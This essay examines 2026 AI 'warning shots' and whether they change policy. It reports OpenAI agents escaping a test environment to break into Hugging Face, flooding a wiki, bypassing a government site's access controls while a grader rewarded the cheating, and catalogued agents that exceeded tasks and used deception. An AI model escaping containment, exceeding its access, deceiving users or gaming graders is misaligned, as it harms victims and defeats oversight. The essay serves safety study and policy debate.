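Outsiders noticed some incidents first. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an offline test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees did not know about the attack for several days. In September, outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages of a little-used German wiki for software developers and found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

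People noticed these failures eventually, but usually because a victim complained or somebody searched old records. Nobody can tell from the published cases how many others remain undiscovered. Two teams could estimate the number by searching the same records independently, but a single company's list isn't enough for this method. If one team found 20 incidents and the other 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be about 20 × 15/10, or 30, of which they would have found 25.

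Unnoticed misbehaviour may also teach a model to misbehave more. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The grading program marked some of its responses correct. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a grading program misses cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely to happen again. If Bengio is right, an AI might learn in training which kinds of failure people overlook, without ever trying to find out.

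In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. This is the clearest example from 2026 of a developer acting on a warning before releasing a model. But such tests catch only models that misbehave while being tested. Since models often suspect that they are in a test, passing one is weaker evidence of alignment than failing one is of misalignment. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

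All of this is weak evidence about deliberate plans. The agents in these cases seem to have been trying to finish tasks that people had given them, not to gain lasting power. They also left written reasoning that investigators could read later. Missing facts did not stop the Medicare agent from getting the data it was after. An AI that planned to take power would have more reason to hide its preparations, so people might take even longer to notice them. But taking power would eventually have large effects, which are harder to miss than copied files.

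Some current agents hide what they do. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used deception. The catalogue shows that agents can already do both at once, but not how often they do, because it includes only known incidents.

### Whether warning shots change policy

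OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot to the world (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*). Several responses followed. The company says it now blocks its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and monitors all of that activity for misalignment. In September it published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework, less than two weeks after the researchers exposed the posts on the wiki (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Senators from both parties demanded information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*). Australia set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

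A less encouraging reaction came within a week of OpenAI's announcement, when Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed a coalition to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many of the same companies had urged the US government not to ban models with downloadable weights. Better defences may be useful, but they do not fix the misalignment that caused the attack. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

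*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) argues that to change policy, an event would have to happen early enough, come as a sudden shock, differ from what people expected and make a strong impression. People would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and somebody would need to have a suitable policy ready. The post considers pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an adequate response. It argues, for example, that if AI helped cause a pandemic, governments might respond by investing in more AI to fight pandemics.

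By these standards, the attack on Hugging Face was sudden and OpenAI admitted that its models had done it, but the immediate harm was limited. The post compares the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline with more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. The pipeline attack caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. The attacks on Ukraine's grid cut power for only a few hours, and few people outside the security community remember them. How much an attack disrupts daily life seems to matter more than how much skill it shows, and an early AI might show a lot of skill while doing little damage.

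Past disasters support both sides. titotal points out that airports made passengers take off their shoes for 20 years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades. The shoe rule is an even better example than titotal realises, because it came from a man's failed attempt in December 2001 to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe. But the rule dealt with only one hiding place, so it also shows how narrow a response can be. Yudkowsky and Soares cite September 11 too, but emphasise that the United States went on to topple the largely unrelated government of Iraq. They think politicians might similarly use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if they already wanted a ban.

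The pessimists' main example is COVID-19. Researchers still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, yet such research largely continues. Christiano saw the pandemic as a reason to doubt that people rise to a new challenge when the stakes are high. The comparison is imperfect because uncertainty about the virus's origin made it easier to do nothing, whereas OpenAI has confirmed that its agents caused the incidents it published.

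Investigators who know which system was responsible may still not know how to fix it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line; the pure oxygen in the cabin made the fire worse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot trace failures this way because they train their models instead of designing each part, so they retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. An agent's written reasoning now gives investigators some idea of why it acted as it did, but much less information than NASA had. Changing the rules or the training may stop the behaviour without removing its cause.

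Repeated small failures could also make people complacent. titotal takes this seriously but thinks a series of increasingly strong attacks would eventually alarm people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each slightly worse incident to seem like old news. In July, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, "We have become numb to all this," while praising OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment and explaining why. The stronger response to the Hugging Face attack shows that people can still be shocked, but we can't tell from it how they would react to the tenth such attack.

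*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that slower and more uneven progress in AI has made early warnings more likely than people once assumed, but that almost nobody is planning what to do about ambiguous ones. For example, a developer or government could decide in advance that an AI's unauthorised access to another organisation's systems will lead to a pause and an outside investigation, even if nobody can yet prove what the AI intended.
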